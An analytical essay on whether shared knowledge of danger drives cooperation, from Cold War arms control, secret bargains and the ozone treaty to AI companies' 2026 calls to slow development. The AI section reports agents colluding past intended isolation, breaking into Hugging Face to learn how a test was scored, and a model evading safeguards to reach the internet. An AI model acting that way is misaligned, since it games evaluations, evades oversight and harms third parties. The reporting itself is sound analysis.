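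Washington and Moscow would probably have set up the hotline even without common knowledge of the danger. Each side only had to know that its messages travelled too slowly, and the line would do no harm if the other side never used it. Satellites, roughly equal arsenals and a common theory of deterrence are enough to explain the 1972 agreements without a shared moment of alarm. The INF Treaty probably depended more on Gorbachev than on the 1985 Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, though some Americans learned from it that they had misjudged Soviet beliefs.

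The test ban is harder to explain this way, because Khrushchev accepted after the crisis what his government had refused two months before it. Even so, a crisis that both sides live through frightens each leader and also shows each that the other is frightened, and the historical record is not enough to separate the two effects.

### The same sentence in 2022 and 2026

In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) jointly repeated the sentence from 1985. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. It had accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty before leaving it. That left New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers to carry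 them. Both countries had met its limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The department could judge this without inspectors because the United States still had its national technical means.

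In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double in size if both countries loaded every missile and bomber to the maximum, which it thinks highly unlikely.

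Some restraint continued after New START expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This is how a player in an assurance game behaves, cooperating as long as the other side does, and satellites make it possible by letting each side monitor the other. But the arrangement is fragile, because without inspections and data exchanges each side has to allow for the worst.

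The United States, Russia and China disagree about which weapons a new treaty should count and who should cut first. American officials want to count Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and to bring in China. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal, at about 620 warheads, is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. Russia wants a broad improvement in relations first. None of these obstacles comes from doubt about the danger, and a joint declaration that nuclear war would be a catastrophe does not settle the disagreements.

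By 2022, people also had less to learn from the 1985 sentence, because diplomats already knew it well. At Geneva it had surprised at least one senior American, and it came with agreed aims for negotiations already under way. The sentence has also always been compatible with building more weapons. A government can agree that nobody would win a nuclear war and still conclude, as Reagan did after watching *The Day After*, that it needs a strong deterrent to prevent one.

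By late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and reaffirmed the sentence. Their declaration also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

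Shane Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocked the leaders for recycling "an ancient vow". Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation useful but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He noted that the five powers' 2022 statement went further by including the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The same five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible results on disarmament.

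The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, roughly 83 per cent fewer than at the peak, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The total is still falling slowly, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use has begun to rise again, and in December 2026 the United States was not negotiating limits with either Russia or China.

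## Cases that test whether common knowledge is necessary or sufficient

The nuclear treaties that followed public recognition of the danger cannot show that the recognition was necessary, because nobody knows what the two governments would have done without it. Cases in which rivals restrained themselves while hiding what they were doing are a better test of necessity, and cases in which they publicly recognised a danger but carried on regardless are a better test of sufficiency.

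In the secret cases, it matters who didn't know about the bargain, because two governments can have common knowledge of it while their own citizens and allies know nothing.

### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States had 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. On 27 October, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal in return for removing his own missiles from Cuba. That night President Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy said the president would agree, but that "the greatest difficulty" was discussing Turkey in public. NATO had formally approved the missiles, and he thought an American announcement would tear the alliance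 apart. He said the removal would take four or five months, and the Soviets would have to keep quiet about it.

Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles, and tried to confirm the other half of the bargain in a private letter. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy explained that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. He offered his word instead, and named two other officials who would vouch for it. Dobrynin asked again whether the president confirmed the understanding, and Kennedy said yes. Because the two men settled it face to face, neither had to wonder whether a message had got lost, which is about as close to common knowledge as two governments can get.

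In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti count only nine American officials who knew about the deal, and Vice President Johnson was not among them. President Kennedy told former president Truman that he had rejected the trade. He also secretly edited a magazine article that attacked his own UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, for suggesting a trade, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). The National Security Archive reports that US Air Force leaders did not know about the deal when the Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963.

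American officials told Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, that the missiles were obsolete and submarines would protect both countries better. Some allies guessed the truth. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that "almost everyone" he talked to believed there had been a deal. The Italian prime minister asked Kennedy about it directly, and Kennedy denied it. The Americans who knew did not fully admit the trade until the late 1980s.

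The case shows that a bargain can work without the public or a country's allies knowing about it. It does not refute the claim that rivals need common knowledge between themselves, since Washington and Moscow had it. Each could also check whether the other was keeping its word, because American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba by ship, and the Jupiters stood upright in open fields.

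But the secrecy led Americans to believe for 25 years that Khrushchev had simply "blinked", and to conclude that firmness, rather than compromise, had ended the crisis.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea from November 1950. *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) estimates that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel took part in the war, including in every major air battle until the spring of 1953. The pilots wore Chinese uniforms, and Stalin ordered them to stay away from the enemy's rear so that the Americans could not capture any of them.

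The disguise soon failed. In March 1951 the CIA (1951) reported that American listeners had intercepted urgent radio traffic in excellent Russian between fighter planes and their ground controllers. A US intelligence estimate the following year described "a de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. But the US government kept this quiet. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that if it had disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation" (Korean War Educator).

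The political scientist Austin Carson calls this "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and found more examples for his book *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that hiding the fighting protects leaders on both sides from hawks at home, and that it also signals restraint to the rival, since a government that hides its pilots probably wants to keep the war small.

It is unclear whether the two governments had common knowledge of the Soviet role. Washington knew about the pilots, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, Stalin probably believed he could keep them secret. If so, he did not know that Washington knew, and the two governments kept the war limited without even second-order knowledge of the fighting between them. This case comes closest of those here to refuting the claim that rivals need common knowledge to act together.

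The case isn't conclusive, because little is known about what Soviet leaders thought, and Stalin may have guessed from press reports of Russian pilots. The danger of a wider war was also public knowledge, although the two governments hid how close they already were to one. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951 after MacArthur had publicly pressed for a wider war.

### How publicity can force a response

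A simple calculation shows why a government might protect its enemy's secret. Suppose the US president loses 2 by tolerating the Soviet pilots, but would lose 10 on average by bombing their bases in China, because that might start a general war. He therefore tolerates them. If a newspaper then prints proof of the pilots, and voters would punish him for doing nothing, he would lose another 12 by tolerating them. That brings the loss to 14, so he bombs the bases. Moscow doesn't want this either, so it has a reason to hide the pilots even if it knows that Washington has found them.

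The extra cost of 12 depends on what voters know about one another. A voter who privately suspects that the pilots are Russian has little reason to protest alone, but an official announcement leads voters to expect that others will join in. A secret can therefore leak quite widely and still protect the two governments. In September 1953 the commander of the US Fifth Air Force told reporters that whole formations of Soviet-flown jets had fought in Korea (The Press' *Soviet Pilots in Korea*, 1953). But the armistice was already two months old, so the disclosure could no longer widen the war.

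John Schuessler, a reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, finds that Carson's theory correctly accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. Schuessler suspects that it works only in wars the great powers could accept losing, and would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, thinks dictators may be more willing to take risks and better at keeping secrets, which could explain part of the pattern. Commercial satellite images and smartphones may also be making the theory less relevant. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, points out that they make covert action much easier to expose, and Carson says little about them in *Secret Wars*.

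In E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson says that a government may also be more willing to intervene in a war if it is confident that its rival won't expose the intervention. An open secret may keep a conflict from growing but make it more likely to start.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), but it has never officially said so. It promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told the Pentagon official Paul Warnke that he thought a country introduced a weapon by testing it or publicly acknowledging it, as Burr and Cohen (2014) recount in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*. Warnke thought that having all the parts was enough. On Rabin's definition, Israel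 could build a bomb and keep its promise as long as the bomb did not become public.

Senior Pentagon officials wanted to press Israel to stop. One of them, David Packard, warned that doing nothing would involve the United States "in a conspiracy with Israel". Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, saw an advantage in silence. In his *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), he argued that the international consequences were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". He admitted that silence would be hard to defend, because America would be ignoring the weapons while claiming to oppose their spread.

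Nixon met Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969. No written record is available, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or display any weapons, and that Nixon dropped the pressure. In 1975, the State Department still refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

Steven Pinker uses the case of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons to show that people sometimes avoid common knowledge on purpose. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), he says the weapons would deter nobody if nobody suspected they existed, but if Israel declared them, its Arab rivals would feel they had to get their own to avoid losing face.

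This is puzzling if everyone already knows that everyone knows. In Goddard's roundtable, the political scientist Dan Reiter asks why a "fig leaf of public denial" should matter in such cases. Part of the answer is legal. Winter-Levy notes that a state that does not admit an act sets no precedent in international law. A declaration would also create a moment when everyone expected Arab leaders to respond. Without one, they can all put off responding indefinitely without any of them looking weaker than the others.

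The silence did not stop Israel from building weapons. It may have restrained Israel's neighbours, since no Arab state has the bomb. But Iraq, Libya and Syria tried to develop one, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Israeli scholar Avner Cohen has argued for gradually relaxing the policy (The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?*).

### Spy planes and spy satellites

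Governments reacted very differently to two kinds of spying that did much the same job. American U-2 planes began photographing the Soviet Union from high altitude in 1956. Soviet radar tracked them, but the Soviet government said little in public, perhaps because it could not yet shoot them down. On 1 May 1960 it shot one down and captured the pilot.

American officials first claimed that the U-2 had been studying the weather. After Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot, they had to change their account without admitting that the White House had made a mistake. One diplomat remembered the result as "a very difficult sort of statement" (ADST's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident*, 2015). President Eisenhower then took responsibility for the flights. Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Khrushchev had known about the flights for years, but he found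 them much harder to overlook after Eisenhower defended them in public.

Three months later an American satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to declare such spying illegal, but it dropped the demand the following year, when it had satellites of its own. The 1972 arms agreements protected these satellites without naming them, and by then the two governments had common knowledge of their use. Citizens could read about the satellites in newspapers, but no president officially confirmed that America had them until Jimmy Carter did on 1 October 1978.

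Both superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons, but neither attacked the other's satellites. Each had a direct interest in restraint because it wanted to keep its own. Satellites were also easier to tolerate than planes because they passed above every country without entering anyone's airspace.

Carter had good reason to speak when he did, because he was negotiating a new arms treaty and needed senators and voters to believe that America could detect Soviet cheating. Leaders benefit from silence when publicity would force them to retaliate, but they may need publicity when an agreement depends on consent at home.

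### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, people around the world knew what an atomic bomb could do. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly voted unanimously, in its first resolution, to set up a commission on eliminating atomic weapons. On 14 June the American financier Bernard Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mine onwards. It would have inspectors, and no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls.

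Either plan would have required one side to hold back alone for a while. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while America still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, America would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

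The failure of the Baruch Plan is only limited evidence that common knowledge of a shared danger is insufficient for cooperation. Stalin said publicly in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war, so the American and Soviet governments did not openly agree about the size of the danger. They also did not yet share it equally, because only the United States had the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered.

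### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such ambiguity. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of other countries signed it on 10 April 1972. They agreed never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and declared that using them "would be repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Everyone knew of the ban and could see who had joined it.

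The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

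The United States had already unilaterally given up its biological weapons in 1969. But Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who moved to America in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were cheating too. The Biological Weapons Convention made it common knowledge that both sides had promised to give up these weapons, but not that either was keeping its promise.

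The same two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty less than seven weeks later. The Soviet Union broke that treaty too, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found the radar in 1983. After years of American complaints, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it.

The difference makes sense if exposure does a government serious harm. Suppose a government gains 2 from cheating if it stays secret and loses 8 if it is exposed. Cheating is then worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below one in five. The chance is almost certainly higher than that for a radar the size of a large building, but may well be lower for a laboratory that could equally be making vaccines. The two treaties differ in other ways too. A government might value germ weapons more than one extra radar, for example. But the leaders,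 the timing and the relations between the governments were nearly the same for both treaties, which makes this the cleanest comparison among the cases.

### Ozone and climate

Governments have recognised climate change about as openly as any danger in history. More than 150 signed a convention on it in 1992. Their representatives approve the summaries of the main UN scientific reports line by line, so each government knows what the others have accepted. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry were about two-thirds higher in 2024 than in 1992.

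The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has left it twice. Governments have taken some action, and forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen since Paris, partly because solar and wind power became much cheaper. But a country that cuts its emissions still pays the whole cost while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. Uncertainty about exactly where the worst thresholds lie also encourages free-riding, even among countries that agree about the danger.

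The depletion of the ozone layer was a similar problem with a much better outcome. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned them almost completely, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

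The hole was an alarming public event, and it would be easy to give it the credit. But in 1987 scientists had not yet established what caused it, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that it had little influence on the talks. Other conditions were unusually good:

- The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if America cut CFCs on its own, it would gain about $1.4 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion.
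- Chemical companies could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come to support international limits in 1986 and stood to sell the replacements.
- Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement.

By the agency's figures, restraint was the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so the United States did not need common knowledge to act. The trade rule helped bring in countries with less to gain. Suppose joining costs a country 3, and staying out costs it 1 in lost trade for each member. It then does better to join once more than three others have. The rule thus turns a free-rider problem into an assurance game, in which each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Poorer countries also received money from a fund set up in 1990.

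Cheating was visible too. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and others traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who had common knowledge | Could rivals see cheating? | Did restraint pay? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles | A few people in the two governments, of the bargain | Yes | Yes, compared with the risk of war | Both sides removed their missiles |
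| Soviet pilots in Korea | Perhaps not even the two governments, of the pilots' role | Yes, by radio interception | Yes, for both | The air war stayed limited |
| Israel's arsenal | Israel and the United States, of their understanding | A test or declaration, yes; the weapons themselves, less so | Silence suited both | Israel built weapons but has not declared them; no Arab state has the bomb |
| Spy satellites | Both governments by 1972; official confirmation for the public in 1978 | Yes | Yes, each wanted to keep its own | Neither attacked the other's |
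| Baruch Plan | Governments and publics, of the bomb's power | Only with inspectors | Not for the side that went first | Arms race |
| Biological weapons | Governments and publics, of the ban | Hardly | The Soviet government thought not | America stopped, the Soviet Union expanded |
| Ozone layer | Governments and publics, of the danger | Mostly | Yes, for the main producers | Countries ended nearly all CFC production |
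| Climate change | Governments and publics, of the danger | Mostly | Often not for a country acting alone | Emissions rose |

One clear counterexample can refute a strict claim, even in a set of cases this small. Climate change and biological weapons both refute the claim that common knowledge of a danger is sufficient for rivals to act together. The Jupiter trade refutes the claim that the public has to know what the rivals have agreed. These cases don't settle whether the rivals themselves need common knowledge, because nobody has established what Stalin thought Washington knew about his pilots.

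Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how often common knowledge helps, or how much. The secret cases probably make secrecy look more successful than it is, because secret bargains that failed quietly may never have been revealed. The factors in the table's columns also occur together too often to separate their effects. In the ozone case, for example, countries benefited from restraint, cheating was visible and everyone knew of the danger, so the agreement might have succeeded without one of the three.

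## AI companies: private fear, public warnings and the call to slow down

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly agreed that AI might wipe out humanity, but they kept racing to develop it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed within hours that the industry should slow down. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each independently delayed some training, but they had not agreed on a common limit.

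### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers.

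Each of the three signatories could see the others' names under the sentence and knew they could see his. That is about as close as a document can bring rivals to common knowledge of a danger. Yet Anthropic released a new model, Claude 2, six weeks later, and Google announced its Gemini models that December. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release, but none promised to build them more slowly.

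This counts against the claim that common knowledge of a danger is enough to produce restraint, though the sentence was vague. It included no probability and no request for action, so one signatory could have put the risk at one in a thousand and another at one in five. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave another reason for not wanting to slow down in 2023. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He accepted the danger but did not think that even joint restraint would achieve much at that point.

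Elon Musk did not sign the sentence, but in March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not. The 2023 sentence had required nothing of the company heads who signed it, while the ban would have ended their main project. No government adopted the ban.

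### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

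That month more than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies put their names to an open letter, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among them were the chief scientist of OpenAI and some of Anthropic's founders. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

OpenAI began to slow down a month before the company heads called for it. On 7 August it announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave Astra and the break-in as reasons for further measures. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its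 latest models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI also suspended its largest planned run of this kind while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety.

OpenAI did all this without a promise from any rival to do the same, so it did not need common knowledge. But it had learned something alarming about its own models and may have wanted to fix them whatever Anthropic did, so this case is a poor test of whether common knowledge is necessary.

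The break-in could still have affected the other companies in two ways. It gave each of them new evidence of the danger, and because it was in the news, each knew that the others had seen the same evidence. The Cuban missile crisis also had both effects, and in both cases they are hard to separate. Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

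In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He claimed that his colleagues voiced fears in private that they softened in public, which Kuran would call preference falsification. If he was right, outsiders who judged the companies by their public statements would have underestimated how worried the staff were.

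Lichtenberg reports that three Anthropic researchers had publicly backed Coxon by 10 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks echoed Coxon's account, and Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate".

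They are more believable because they were criticising a company they still worked for. But their fears were already fairly public. Hubinger had published research for years on how AI systems might deceive their developers, and the July letter had already shown that many employees wanted a slower pace. His comments about his employer's lack of a plan were more surprising.

Coxon's post reached far more people than similar resignations had.

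| Who resigned | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than either, and looks to the audience to explain the different response. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September polls found that at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed one in their own area. Lichtenberg also suggests that the post may have spread simply because people kept seeing it, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false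 one, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

The social network X shows the number of views under each post, so anyone who read Coxon's post could see that millions of others had seen it too. This made it closer to a public event than a letter to each reader would have been. But the heads of rival companies could have learned that people at Anthropic were afraid without the post reaching an audience of 100 million.

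The audience for Coxon's post probably mattered more to politicians. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. If voters know that other voters are alarmed, a company that races has more reason to expect strict laws. The post may therefore have affected the companies mainly by making racing less attractive, rather than by giving them information about one another.

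### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

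His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also specified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

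Within about three hours, Musk had replied that "Dario is right", and Altman had replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

The quick replies might well have come from people who had wanted to slow down for some time and were waiting for a rival to go first, but they might also have come from people who thought they had nothing to lose by replying. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Musk had some reason to be friendly because he sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity.

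It is also unclear whether Coxon's resignation prompted the essay. Amodei did not give it as one of his reasons, and Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response. Anthropic's head of public policy posted a list of proposed laws the same day, which suggests the company had been preparing for more than a few days. The resignation may have affected the essay's date more than its content.

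In the September statements, the heads of three rival companies said that they wanted a slower pace, which went beyond the 2023 sentence warning that AI was dangerous. In an assurance game, it is more useful for each of them to know that the others want to slow down than to know that they consider AI dangerous, provided they believe it.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic began by bringing in outside evaluators. On 18 September it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees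 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

There was less sign of a slower pace. On 5 November METR published its findings, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. This shows how fast a company can be moving while its chief executive calls for everyone to slow down, but it does not prove that Anthropic ignored that advice, because much of the acceleration may have come before September. By mid-November the research group Epoch AI was testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that OpenAI had slowed in August, and both were on sale to the public.

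The delays became more substantial in the autumn. In September, OpenAI put off training its most powerful models after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. He described this as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Lotz notes that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

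Amodei's announcement came with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law. One part would limit full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds ever better AI without human guidance. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days after training, and that a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic would meanwhile voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

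The effect of a wait depends on how long each new model takes to develop. The table shows the reduction in new models per year if a company can start on the next model only when the wait is over.

| Time to develop each model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 33% |
| 60 days | 19% | 60% |
| 14 days | 50% | 87% |

A 14-day wait would therefore hardly affect a company that spends six months on each model, and would matter mainly if self-improvement became very fast. Amodei likewise defends the wait as a way to stop the shortest self-improvement loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The table overstates the effect, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

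Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Anthropic's speed limit would allow any level of ability if a company reached it slowly enough, whereas OpenAI's proposal would limit the level itself. Even if the two companies agreed completely about the danger, they would still have to negotiate over which limit to adopt.

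### Objections to the call

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the companies were already free to slow down. The delays of August and November support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic each acted without waiting for anyone. But a company in an assurance game still has good reason not to stop if it thinks its rivals will carry on. Anthropic had made this argument itself in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It thought stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against companies that do nothing until a law arrives than against the idea that a long slowdown has to be joint.

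Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, warned about concentrated power. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Evaluators and tests could favour large companies, since few small ones could match the $1 billion Anthropic plans to spend on evaluation.

The political scientist Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race when its head, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he did not trust the industry to police itself. He also observed that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

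A warning from the leading AI company is weak evidence for its rivals, because the leader gains from a slowdown whether or not the danger is serious. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is serious. If the leader would be 90 per cent likely to call for a slowdown when the danger is serious and 60 per cent likely when it is not, the call should raise the rival's estimate only to 60 per cent. An action that sets back the leader's own work is more convincing. If the leader would be 50 per cent likely to delay its own training when the danger is serious and 5 per cent likely when it is not, the delay should raise the rival's estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

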